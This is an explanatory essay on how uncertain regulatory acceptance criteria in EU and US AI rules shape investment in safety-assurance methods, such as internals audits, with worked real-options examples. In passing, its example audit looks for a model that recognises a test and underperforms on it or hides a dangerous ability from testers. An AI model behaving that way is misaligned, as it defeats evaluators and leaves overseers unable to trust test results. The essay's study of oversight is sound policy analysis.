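# How Uncertain Regulatory Acceptance Criteria Shape Investment in AI Safety Methods

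## What acceptance criteria are, and what AI rules now ask for

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that safety evidence must meet for a regulator, auditor or other assessor to accept it as sufficient. In long-regulated industries, companies can usually find out what these conditions are. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States, for example, can learn in some detail which trials the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly cannot, because both the rules and the techniques for showing that an AI system is safe are new. People disagree about whether this uncertainty discourages companies from investing in better techniques. Some think companies hold back money until they know what evidence an assessor will accept. Others think that setting criteria too early would exclude new techniques, so leaving the criteria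 open maintains or even increases investment in them. Still others think clear criteria matter less than whether anyone requires companies to produce evidence at all.

Suppose an outside team offers to audit the internals of a model that an AI company is about to release. Ordinary safety tests measure behaviour by giving the model questions or tasks and scoring its output. The outside team would record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and search them for things the output does not reveal, such as the model recognising a test and underperforming on it. The audit would take months of engineers' time and a lot of computing power, and the company could not recover the money if the results proved useless. The company might benefit directly by finding a fault and fixing it. The rest of the benefit depends on whether an official in Brussels or Sacramento,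 or an auditor the company has yet to hire, will give the audit any weight, which the company cannot find out in advance.

The audit is an assurance method, a technique for producing evidence that a system is safe, as are tests and mathematical proofs. A company can assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the example, the main claim might be that the model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. A supporting claim would be that the company's tests would have revealed an ability to do so. The internals audit would support a further claim, that the model did not hide this ability during the tests. A judge could accept the audit as sound and still find the whole argument weak.

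A rule may also affect spending on assurance methods differently from spending on products. A rule that delays new models might increase spending on ways to test them, while one that speeds models to market might leave the tests unchanged.

### How criteria can be unclear

Sometimes nobody has written the criteria. When the European Union (EU) adopted legal duties for high-risk AI in 2024, the technical standards meant to specify those duties did not exist.

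More often, criteria exist but their wording leaves their meaning open. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook whose safety chapter is for the makers of the most capable models. Much of it depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. This definition doesn't settle what counts as suitable or necessary. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published more than a year after the Code, is a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who inside a company manages risk. It examines the commitment's literal wording, context and purpose, and ends with a checklist. The measure at the centre of the commitment already listed arrangements that count as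 compliance, but companies must follow the list "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so even this safe harbour depends on what "appropriate" means.

Criteria can also be secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to warrant government attention, using a classified benchmark and threshold. A company cannot plan for a secret criterion, even if it is exact.

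Even when everyone can read a criterion, different assessors may reach different verdicts. Six AI companies agreed in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two of them could meet that commitment through assessments with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the observation is hard to fault.

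These defects need different remedies. Writing a standard can fix a missing criterion, and issuing guidance can fix a vague one. Secrecy is often deliberate, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass without making it any safer. This is a form of gaming, which means meeting the letter of a known criterion without achieving its purpose. Unpredictable judgement may persist however carefully the rules are written, because companies learn how a judge decides mainly from a record of past decisions.

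Stringency is how much evidence a judge demands, which is separate from how clear the demand is. A duty to file a safety report by the day of release, whatever the report contains, is clear and lenient. A duty to prove that a model will never assist an attack is clear and, with present methods, impossible to meet. A duty to take adequate precautions is vague, and might turn out to be lenient or impossible to meet. People easily confuse stringency with vagueness. Suppose a regulator announces a rule that is both demanding and vague, and the company drops the internals audit the following month. Its managers may have been unable to tell what would count, or they may have understood that the audit would fall short. A clearer rule would save the audit only if the managers had been in doubt; otherwise, it would just confirm that the audit was a poor purchase.

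### Prescriptive, performance-based and principles-based standards

Rules also differ in how much they specify. A prescriptive standard specifies the method or test that a company must use. A performance-based standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. A principles-based standard states a broad aim, such as "adequate" risk management, and leaves its meaning to judgement. The safety chapter of the EU Code contains all three.

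Its security rules come closest to prescribing specific measures. Companies must encrypt the parameters of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up the trained network) with "at least 256-bit security" and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip. A company may use another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice in its report to the regulator.

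The shortcut for less capable models is an example of a performance-based standard. A company can skip outside evaluation, among other duties, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company already understands. As part of the proof, the company must show that the new model does not outscore the reference model by more than a negligible margin on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The company chooses the benchmarks, which must be state of the art.

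Most of the remaining text consists of principles. Safety measures must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust".

Under a rule like the encryption rule, an internals audit would earn credit only after someone added it to the list. It would also earn little credit under the benchmark comparison, because it doesn't produce a benchmark score. It might earn credit under a broad principle, but only if the person applying the principle agrees.

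### The EU Code of Practice

The Code exists because of the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the date it will take full effect. Makers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risks peculiar to the most advanced models, have extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can meet these duties by following the Code or show compliance by other appropriate methods. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall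 under the Code's safety chapter.

Its core is a commitment by each company to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", which the company will itself "use to decide whether the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable". The company sets out these criteria in its Framework, a written risk policy. For each risk, it defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. Every company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these four, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The company then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat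 the assessment.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This makes the report close to a safety case. The company must submit it by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The procedure does not require the AI Office to reply before release.

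In the Code, "acceptance criteria" are a company's own limits on how much risk it will tolerate. They do not settle what evidence would convince the AI Office that the company has stayed within those limits, which the Code describes mostly with adjectives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards committing to thresholds in advance as critical because it stops a company from adjusting its tolerance to suit a particular release. This protection is limited, since a company may set its thresholds just two weeks before release and revise its Framework later if it records how and why.

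This text only partly supports the internals audit. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Companies must also use techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, which the audit looks for, and must give evaluators access to activations "as appropriate". But the audit is not among the examples of evaluation methods, which include question-and-answer sets, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. Under the recitals, innovations that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently will count as "meriting consideration for wider adoption", which does not guarantee acceptance, and a company that relies on an innovative process must record why it chose it. A lawyer could use the same pages to argue that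 the audit is optional or, if enough leading researchers adopt it, that the company must include it.

It is also uncertain whether the AI Office could judge such an audit. When the Code came out in 2025, its drafting chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and they wanted regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, to make it more predictable for companies.

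### The EU's late standards for high-risk AI

High-risk AI falls under a separate part of the Act, for which the EU intended to supply much firmer criteria through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, companies that follow it have a presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, describes them as "automatically deemed compliant with the corresponding EU legislation". This gives a company about as much certainty as it could ask for when deciding which evidence to buy.

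The standards came late. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary measure" that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025. A draft that does well in consultation can skip the formal vote, and any comments are held for the next version. This saves time, but a company that builds its testing around the first edition has to plan for an early second one.

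One standard is now in place, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, called it the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, so for three months companies had an adopted standard that gave them no legal protection. A quality management standard also governs only how a company organises and records its work, and does not set the test result that makes a system safe enough.

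Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties themselves. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives makers of standalone high-risk systems, in eight categories of use, until 2 December 2027 to comply. The deadline for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws is August 2028. The amendment did not change the stringency or wording of the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight.

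The process has been hard to follow from outside. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work. A company that cannot follow the drafting is less able to predict what the criteria will be.

### Rules in the United States

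California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses its title to describe the law's approach. The state trusts the developers of the most advanced models "to design and implement appropriate risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them", and public bodies can then check the claims. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 is partly meant to generate evidence about what good criteria would be, which later rules can use. As it carries out the law, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a company's risk framework should be. New York and Illinois have followed SB 53's model.

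Illinois went further in one respect by requiring annual audits by independent third parties under SB 315, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has since passed two laws about the auditors themselves. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits, while SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for audit organisations. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a licensing scheme. A team that sells internals audits could therefore face questions about its credentials before anyone looks at its method.

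President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gives agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

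The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this design because the public has no definition of a covered model, and because the same official sets and applies the standard with no outside check on errors. Both criticisms are fair, but the threshold has a narrower purpose than an acceptance criterion usually has. It sorts models by what they can do, so a developer whose model crosses it learns that the government wants to examine the model, but not which safety evidence would be accepted. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but noted that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the review window before release.

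Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with the president. It covers internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, but has no legal force. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adopted the phrase "morally binding" to describe it, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".

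*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each company undertook to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. Companies will therefore engage their auditors up to a month before the standards have to exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, and Desai wants the signatories to fill this gap. Because the criteria are still being formed, the company with an internals audit on offer could write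 that audit into its own minimum standards in January. Nobody outside the company would have grounds to object or be obliged to give the audit any weight.

The Free Press Journal reported that the Accord leaves room for future federal legislation. Congress could therefore still require developers to get the government's consent before releasing a model.

### Disclosure and process, with little approval

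The FDA must approve a new drug before anyone may market it, and must approve or clear most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. By contrast, AI rules mostly require developers to write, disclose or organise something.

| Rule | Who sets the bar for "safe enough" | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, with later scrutiny by the AI Office | The company finds the risks acceptable and reports its reasons |
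| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | The AI Act, with harmonised standards as they arrive | A conformity assessment, which the company usually does itself |
| California SB 53 | The company | Disclosure, with no approval |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; the NSA sets only a capability threshold | Nothing compulsory |
| White House Accord | The company | Nothing compulsory |
| US drug law | The FDA | FDA approval |

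Once they apply, the EU's high-risk duties will come closest to requiring approval before a system is sold. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, companies assess their own systems in most of the standalone high-risk categories. Makers of biometric systems may do so only if they have followed a harmonised standard, and must otherwise use an outside body. The delay in the standards therefore affects who assesses biometric systems as well as what the assessor will look for.

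The lack of an approval step also helps keep criteria unclear. Each time the FDA approves a product, other companies can learn something about what it accepts. The agency can also qualify a method separately from any product, which means formally deciding that the method is acceptable for a stated use by any applicant. A regulator that only receives reports has no such occasion to announce that an argument was good enough. The AI Office can read a company's justification, find nothing to object to and stay silent, so the next company considering an internals audit learns nothing about what the office accepts.

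## The case that unclear criteria hold back investment

A company that cannot find out what the AI Office accepts may pay for an internals audit anyway, or it may wait until somebody publishes criteria. Waiting can be the better choice even when the audit looks profitable. Economists explained why in the 1980s, in research unrelated to AI or safety evidence.

### The option to wait

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), Ben Bernanke tried to explain why investment rises and falls over the business cycle. He assumed that a company cannot undo an investment and can learn more about the likely return by waiting. Both assumptions fit the internals audit. A company in this position has the option to wait until the uncertainty clears. That option has a value of its own, and the company gives it up by investing. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994),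 developed this reasoning into a general account of how firms decide on equipment, staff and new products.

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to build the capacity to run internals audits. The capacity will be worth $30 million to the developer if the regulator accepts such audits as evidence, and nothing if the regulator rejects them. The developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects the regulator to publish its criteria in a year. Building now has an expected payoff of $15 million, for an expected gain of $5 million, so a manager who approves every project with a positive expected gain would go ahead.

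The developer does better to wait a year, when it will know the answer and will spend the 10 only if the answer is yes. It then has an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing, which averages 10. A gain next year is worth less than the same gain today, so at a discount rate of 10% the developer divides by 1.1 and gets about 9.1. Building at once would also be profitable on average, but by about 4.1 less.

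In the 1980 working paper behind the article, Bernanke argued that a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will regret investing multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs 0.9 because an expected gain of 10 arrives a year late. The chance of regret is one half and the mistake would cost 10, so the product is 5 and the company should wait.

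The developer would still wait if acceptance were worth 60 instead of 30, since building now would yield 20 and waiting 22.7. For building now to do as well as waiting, acceptance would have to be worth 120, twelve times the cost, or the developer would have to be about 85% sure of acceptance at the original payoffs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) studies projects whose costs and benefits drift continuously, and finds that for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values" a company should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

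The answer changes if the method is useful to the developer even without regulatory acceptance. Suppose the audits would catch enough faults to be worth 12 even if the regulator ignored them. Building now is then worth 21 on average and costs 10, for a gain of 11. Waiting brings a gain of either 20 or 2, which averages 11, or 10 after discounting. The developer should build immediately, because the regulator's decision would not change its choice to build. Building immediately remains the better choice even if a rejected method loses a little money, as long as that method is worth more than about 8.2.

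| Case (millions of dollars; cost 10, even odds) | Build now | Wait for the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 30 with acceptance, nothing without; criteria in one year | 5 | 9.1 |
| Worth 60 with acceptance, nothing without; criteria in one year | 20 | 22.7 |
| Worth 30 with acceptance, 12 without; criteria in one year | 11 | 10 |
| Worth 30 with acceptance, nothing without; criteria in eight years | 5 | 4.7 |

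How much unclear criteria delay investment in a method depends on how much of the method's value comes from regulatory acceptance. A test that engineers run every day to catch bugs should get funding whatever the rules are, even if there are none. Unclear criteria threaten investment in methods whose main purpose is to convince outsiders, such as formal audit reports or proofs that a system has a property the developer's own staff already believed it had.

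Whether a company delays investment also depends on when it expects an answer. Bernanke noted that uncertainty does not affect the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon, because the company would learn nothing by waiting. In the example, the developer would wait up to about seven years. A government that promises criteria can therefore hold back more investment than one that offers no prospect of any. The EU's standards for high-risk AI have been about a year or two away since 2023, so companies have always had a reason to wait for them. Where a regulator's judgement is likely to stay unpredictable, a company may as well invest now.

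Clear criteria would not always raise spending. If the regulator had published its criteria on the first day, the developer would have built the audits only if they would be accepted, whereas a developer that had to decide without knowing would have built them in every case. Early publication avoids the year's wait and any spending on a method that nobody accepts. Avoiding the wait is worth just 0.9 to the developer, but the public may lose more from it, because every model released in the meantime goes out without the audit. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes frontier AI development as having a release every six months, so a year's wait would cover two releases.

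### The first company pays to teach the regulator

The investor in Bernanke's model learns by waiting. Waiting may not help an AI developer, because a regulator often decides what it will accept only when someone brings it a real case. If every developer waits, the criteria stay unclear.

The developer that brings the case suffers a pioneer disadvantage, the extra time and cost of being first to take a new kind of product or evidence to a regulator. With an internals audit, it would have to explain to officials what activations are and why a pattern in them suggests a model is hiding an ability. It would also have to agree with them on what counts as a finding, repeat experiments they did not trust, and perhaps wait while the agency hired someone able to check the work. The economist Ariel Dora Stern has measured this kind of burden for medical devices. Once the regulator has decided, other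 developers can use the precedent without having done the work to establish it.

In the first example, if teaching the regulator costs another 6, the pioneer's expected gain of 5 becomes a loss of 1, so it does not go ahead. If it had, a second developer could have read the decision a year later and expected to gain 9.1. The combined expected gain would have been 8.1 for the two developers, and about 35 for five. They all miss out on this gain because the company that has to go first expects to lose money.

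Lowering the cost of teaching the regulator doesn't entirely solve the problem. If it cost 2, the pioneer could expect to gain 3, but each developer would still prefer the 9.1 that comes from letting a competitor go first. Publishing decisions in detail strengthens the incentive to wait, because a clearer precedent is more useful to followers. Keeping decisions private would remove that incentive, but then every company would have to teach the regulator the same lesson.

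The first company to teach officials about internals audits may gain an advantage. The officials are likely to judge later audits by its example, and a competitor with a different technique would have to argue against that example. This advantage could outweigh what the company spends on teaching them, but the company can count on it only if it expects the regulator to accept its audit.

### Small assurance firms and their funders

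A large developer that pays for a method that isn't accepted can still try it on its own models, but a firm that sells only assurance has no models of its own. If its customers' regulators and auditors give its reports no weight, the firm may have nothing to sell, which puts it in the first row of the table. It is also likely to have invested everything in one or two methods, while a large developer can fund ten and write off seven. The example treated an even chance of losing 10 as tolerable, but a firm with 10 in the bank would have an even chance of closing.

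Waiting is no easier for such a firm, because it has to pay salaries in the meantime. Its funders wait instead. A venture investor can put the money into another company this year and return once the criteria are published, by which time the firm may have closed.

In *Assuring growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a version of this argument to the British government. They wrote about companies developing new assurance technology, including tools for inspecting a model's internals, and argued that doubt about future regulation was "making it harder for companies to set R&D priorities". They wanted the government to announce a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards, so that firms could plan around it, and to spend £10 million on seed grants and £50 million on prizes and other payments for results. They also said that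 firms did not know which products AI developers would find most useful and that demand was weak, problems that clear rules would only partly remove.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) accepts much of this argument. It says that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems or the firms assuring them should meet. The government set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which supplies some of the early money that cautious investors would withhold.

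The same document contains two facts that weaken the argument. First, Britain's AI assurance market already had more than 524 companies and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and 80% of its specialised firms showed signs of growth. Unclear standards may have slowed this market, but they did not prevent it from developing. Second, certification, a common way to make criteria definite, can be too expensive for small firms. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost led many firms to opt out.

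### Who makes this argument about AI

Much of the pressure for clearer criteria comes from people who sell assurance, insure AI or campaign for more outside checking. They have an interest in the outcome, but they could still be right, and they are best placed to see customers hesitate.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, lists "a lack of clear regulatory expectations" among the reasons demand for independent assurance has stalled. The list appears in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust*, a summary of its longer report *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The report belongs to a series that the assurance firm Resaro says, in *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, it is launching with Partnership on AI.

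Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, comes closest to the language of the option to wait. Wahl writes that many organisations are in "wait-and-see mode" and reluctant to invest in assurance until regulation becomes clearer. Griffin Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI liability insurance and had a representative at the workshop behind the Partnership on AI report. Common standards are useful to insurers, who need a way to tell careful customers from careless ones. Wahl lists regulation third among five barriers. The other four are that companies underestimate the risks of AI, do not know that independent assurance exists, worry about giving outsiders access to their models, and already have their own testing teams. Clear criteria might help with some of these but would change little for a company that sees no risk.

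The accounts also differ on what the regulatory barrier is. Wahl and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* calls it fragmentation, meaning that different places have different rules. A company facing three clear but incompatible rulebooks has high compliance costs but no reason to wait, unless it expects the three to converge. All of these accounts concern buying assurance from outside firms. Weak sales would discourage those firms from inventing new methods, but a developer could refuse every outside audit and still fund its own research into model internals.

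Practitioners also describe difficulty knowing when to stop gathering evidence. In *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, published on the website of the British technology trade body techUK, the consultancy Synoptix reduces the problem to the question "have I done enough to be confident?" It argues that organisations endorse principles such as fairness and transparency, then struggle to work out what those principles require in practice. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* illustrates the same problem with the choice of whether a system should pass an audit at 50%, 80% or 81%. Yet Synoptix, which works in assurance, opposes standard checklists because they cannot cover every model and use, and prefers a safety case. It therefore wants criteria for how much evidence is enough that do not prescribe a method, and these are harder to write than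 principles or checklists.

Some methods need clear criteria more than others. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government adviser, uses a definition from accounting in which an assurance engagement requires "suitable criteria", the benchmarks against which the assessor measures the subject. The paper's range of techniques runs from impact assessments, which leave room for ambiguity and judgement, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement and does not work if the requirement is ambiguous. If regulators leave their aims vague, companies may shift the money they do spend from proofs towards written assessments, because a team cannot start a proof until someone has stated what to prove.

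Other advocates point to industries where common standards helped a market for assurance to grow. Jake Taylor, who helped to establish the federal AI safety effort at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. NIST has run a programme to validate these modules since 1995, and Taylor credits it with building the market for trustworthy ones. He wants similar public tests for AI, with federal agencies asking suppliers for evidence from those tests. Taylor now heads Axiomatic AI, a company that could gain from demand for verified systems. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, uses finance as its example. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, it notes that investors had no standard way to check a company's accounts before the US securities laws of 1933 and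 1934.

Both precedents support the case for clear criteria less strongly than its advocates need, because in each one the criteria arrived together with a demand for evidence. Federal purchasing gave suppliers a reason to have their encryption validated, and the securities laws required companies to disclose their finances. Assurance providers seem to want both clear criteria and demand. According to the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, providers widely thought that regulators could help by developing standards and by driving demand.

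Funders have also begun to support audit work before any official criteria exist. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits of leading AI models. He and more than 30 other experts proposed a graded scale of "AI Assurance Levels". The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, and that its donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. An insurer that helps to shape the scale may be able to use it later, so the uncertainty gave this donor, at least, a reason to contribute early.

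### Firms that invested despite the uncertainty

*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) found that companies facing unsettled rules do not necessarily postpone investment, even when they have the option to wait. It studied companies that made up 80% of Germany's power generation industry, at a time when it was unclear how the EU's scheme for trading carbon dioxide permits would develop. A power station lasts for decades, and the future price and allocation of permits could determine which kinds of plant turned out to be good investments. The companies invested even though the case for waiting looked strong.

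Hoffmann and colleagues traced this to three motives. Companies wanted to secure resources that would give them an advantage over slower competitors. They also wanted to use resources they already had, where a new investment would make an old one more valuable. And they wanted to relieve social pressure to act on carbon. The publisher's summary, *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), particularly emphasizes social expectations as a driver of investment in the electricity industry.

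An AI developer could have the same reasons to fund an internals audit. It might want to hire scarce researchers before its competitors do, get more out of interpretability work it already pays for, or reassure its staff and customers. Investors already ask for assurance evidence when they examine a company, and insurers weigh it when deciding on cover, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. None of these returns requires a regulator's approval. In the worked example, they raise the value of a rejected method, and once that value passes 8.2 the developer should stop waiting. The German findings therefore fit the theory quite well, but they rule out the stronger claim that uncertainty alone stops investment.

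Studies of power companies' investment under uncertain permit prices are limited evidence about AI. A power station can sell electricity whatever happens to permit prices, but some safety evidence has no use beyond satisfying a regulator. A case study of companies that invested also cannot measure how much more they would have spent under settled rules. Schwark (2009), in *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, found that researchers disagreed on whether regulatory uncertainty triggers or hampers investment.

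A German survey suggests that the effect depends on the company. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (2017) reports that 9.1% of companies had postponed investment because of energy policy, compared with 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million. This is the opposite of what the argument about small assurance firms implies, although many small companies may have had no big energy project to postpone.

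Organisations also drop projects for many reasons other than regulatory uncertainty. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews research, journalism and industry reports on why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. It lists a lack of regulatory guidance alongside poor data, high costs, loss of management support, and lack of customer demand. The review covers AI products, but most of the same problems could also end a plan for a new assurance method.

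The most direct challenge comes from *Waiting or Acting*, an analysis of polluting companies in the United States, which found that uncertainty about environmental regulation led them to do more green research and development. To separate the effect of uncertainty from other influences, the paper used political polarisation in congressional votes on the environment, and treated the proposal of a new power-plant rule in 2018 as a sudden shock. Both approaches showed an effect in the same direction. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the German case study, and it concerns research, which is closer to developing assurance methods than building power stations is.

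The author explains the result by treating research as a growth option, a small payment that lets a company expand later if conditions turn out well. In the worked example, suppose a pilot audit costs 1, and without it the developer could not build the full capacity when the criteria appear. The pilot lets the developer obtain the 9.1 from waiting, for a net gain of 8.1. If the future is more uncertain, with a one-in-four chance that acceptance is worth 60, building at once still yields 5 on average, but the pilot's net gain rises to about 10.4. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for running the pilot and delaying everything else.

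The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a cleaner process is likely to help under almost any strict rule, while a regulator may refuse a particular kind of safety evidence outright. Some AI developers may also gather more evidence than they expect to need, in case the criteria prove demanding. But if a developer invests according to expected returns, unclear criteria should discourage cheap research the least and expensive routine use the most. It would pay a few researchers to study the internals of a small model, but put off the months of work needed to audit each model it releases.

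## The case for leaving criteria open

The developer in the earlier example could put off building its internals audits because nobody was yet demanding evidence from it. But a company that follows the EU Code must justify its safety decisions at each release, so it has to choose how much evidence to gather before it learns how much the AI Office wants. Unclear criteria can then lead the company to do more than a clear rule would have required.

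### Spending against an unknown requirement

Many laws depend on words such as "reasonable", and a court decides what they mean only after a firm has acted. The economist John Calfee and the legal scholar Richard Craswell studied the effects of this uncertainty in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) contains the mathematics and shows two opposing effects. A careless firm may escape punishment, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care lowers the firm's chance of being punished, which gives it a reason to do more than the law would have required.

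Suppose that failing a safety review costs a developer $15 million, and that the evidence needed to pass costs $10 million on average. A developer that knows the figure is exactly $10 million spends that much, because it is cheaper than failing, and has no reason to spend more. Now suppose the developer knows only that the reviewer will demand evidence costing between $8 million and $12 million, with every figure equally likely. Once it has spent $8 million, each further $1 million lowers its chance of failing by 25 percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by $3.75 million, so it spends the full $12 million.

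If the requirement could fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the average is still 10, but each million cuts the chance of failing by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.75 million. The developer would lose a quarter of every million it spent, so it spends nothing and expects to fail. In general, if failing costs K million and one more million lowers the chance of failing by f, spending that million pays only if K × f is greater than 1. Total spending must also be less than K million, or the developer would do better to fail.

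| Requirement (millions of dollars) | Cost of failing | What the developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Between 8 and 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Between 5.5 and 14.5 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Between 0 and 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 20 | 25 | 20 |

As the range widens, spending rises to almost 15 and then collapses, because guaranteeing a pass now costs more than failing. The last row is the most favourable to open criteria. With 25 at stake, the developer spends twice the average requirement, and a regulator that announced a figure of 10 would halve the developer's spending. This result depends on enforcement. If the chance of a check is only three in five, the expected cost of failing falls from 25 to 15, and the developer goes back to spending nothing.

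The effect of uncertainty also depends on the form of the penalty. In the table, a developer that narrowly fails loses as much as one that did nothing. Calfee and Craswell also considered penalties that start at zero and grow with the shortfall, in line with the harm it does. Under those penalties, uncertainty leads firms to do too little, never too much. If the developer paid 1.5 for each million of shortfall, it would spend about 9.3 in the narrow case and 6.7 in the wide one. A regulator that responds to a thin safety report by asking for some more tests is imposing this kind of graduated penalty.

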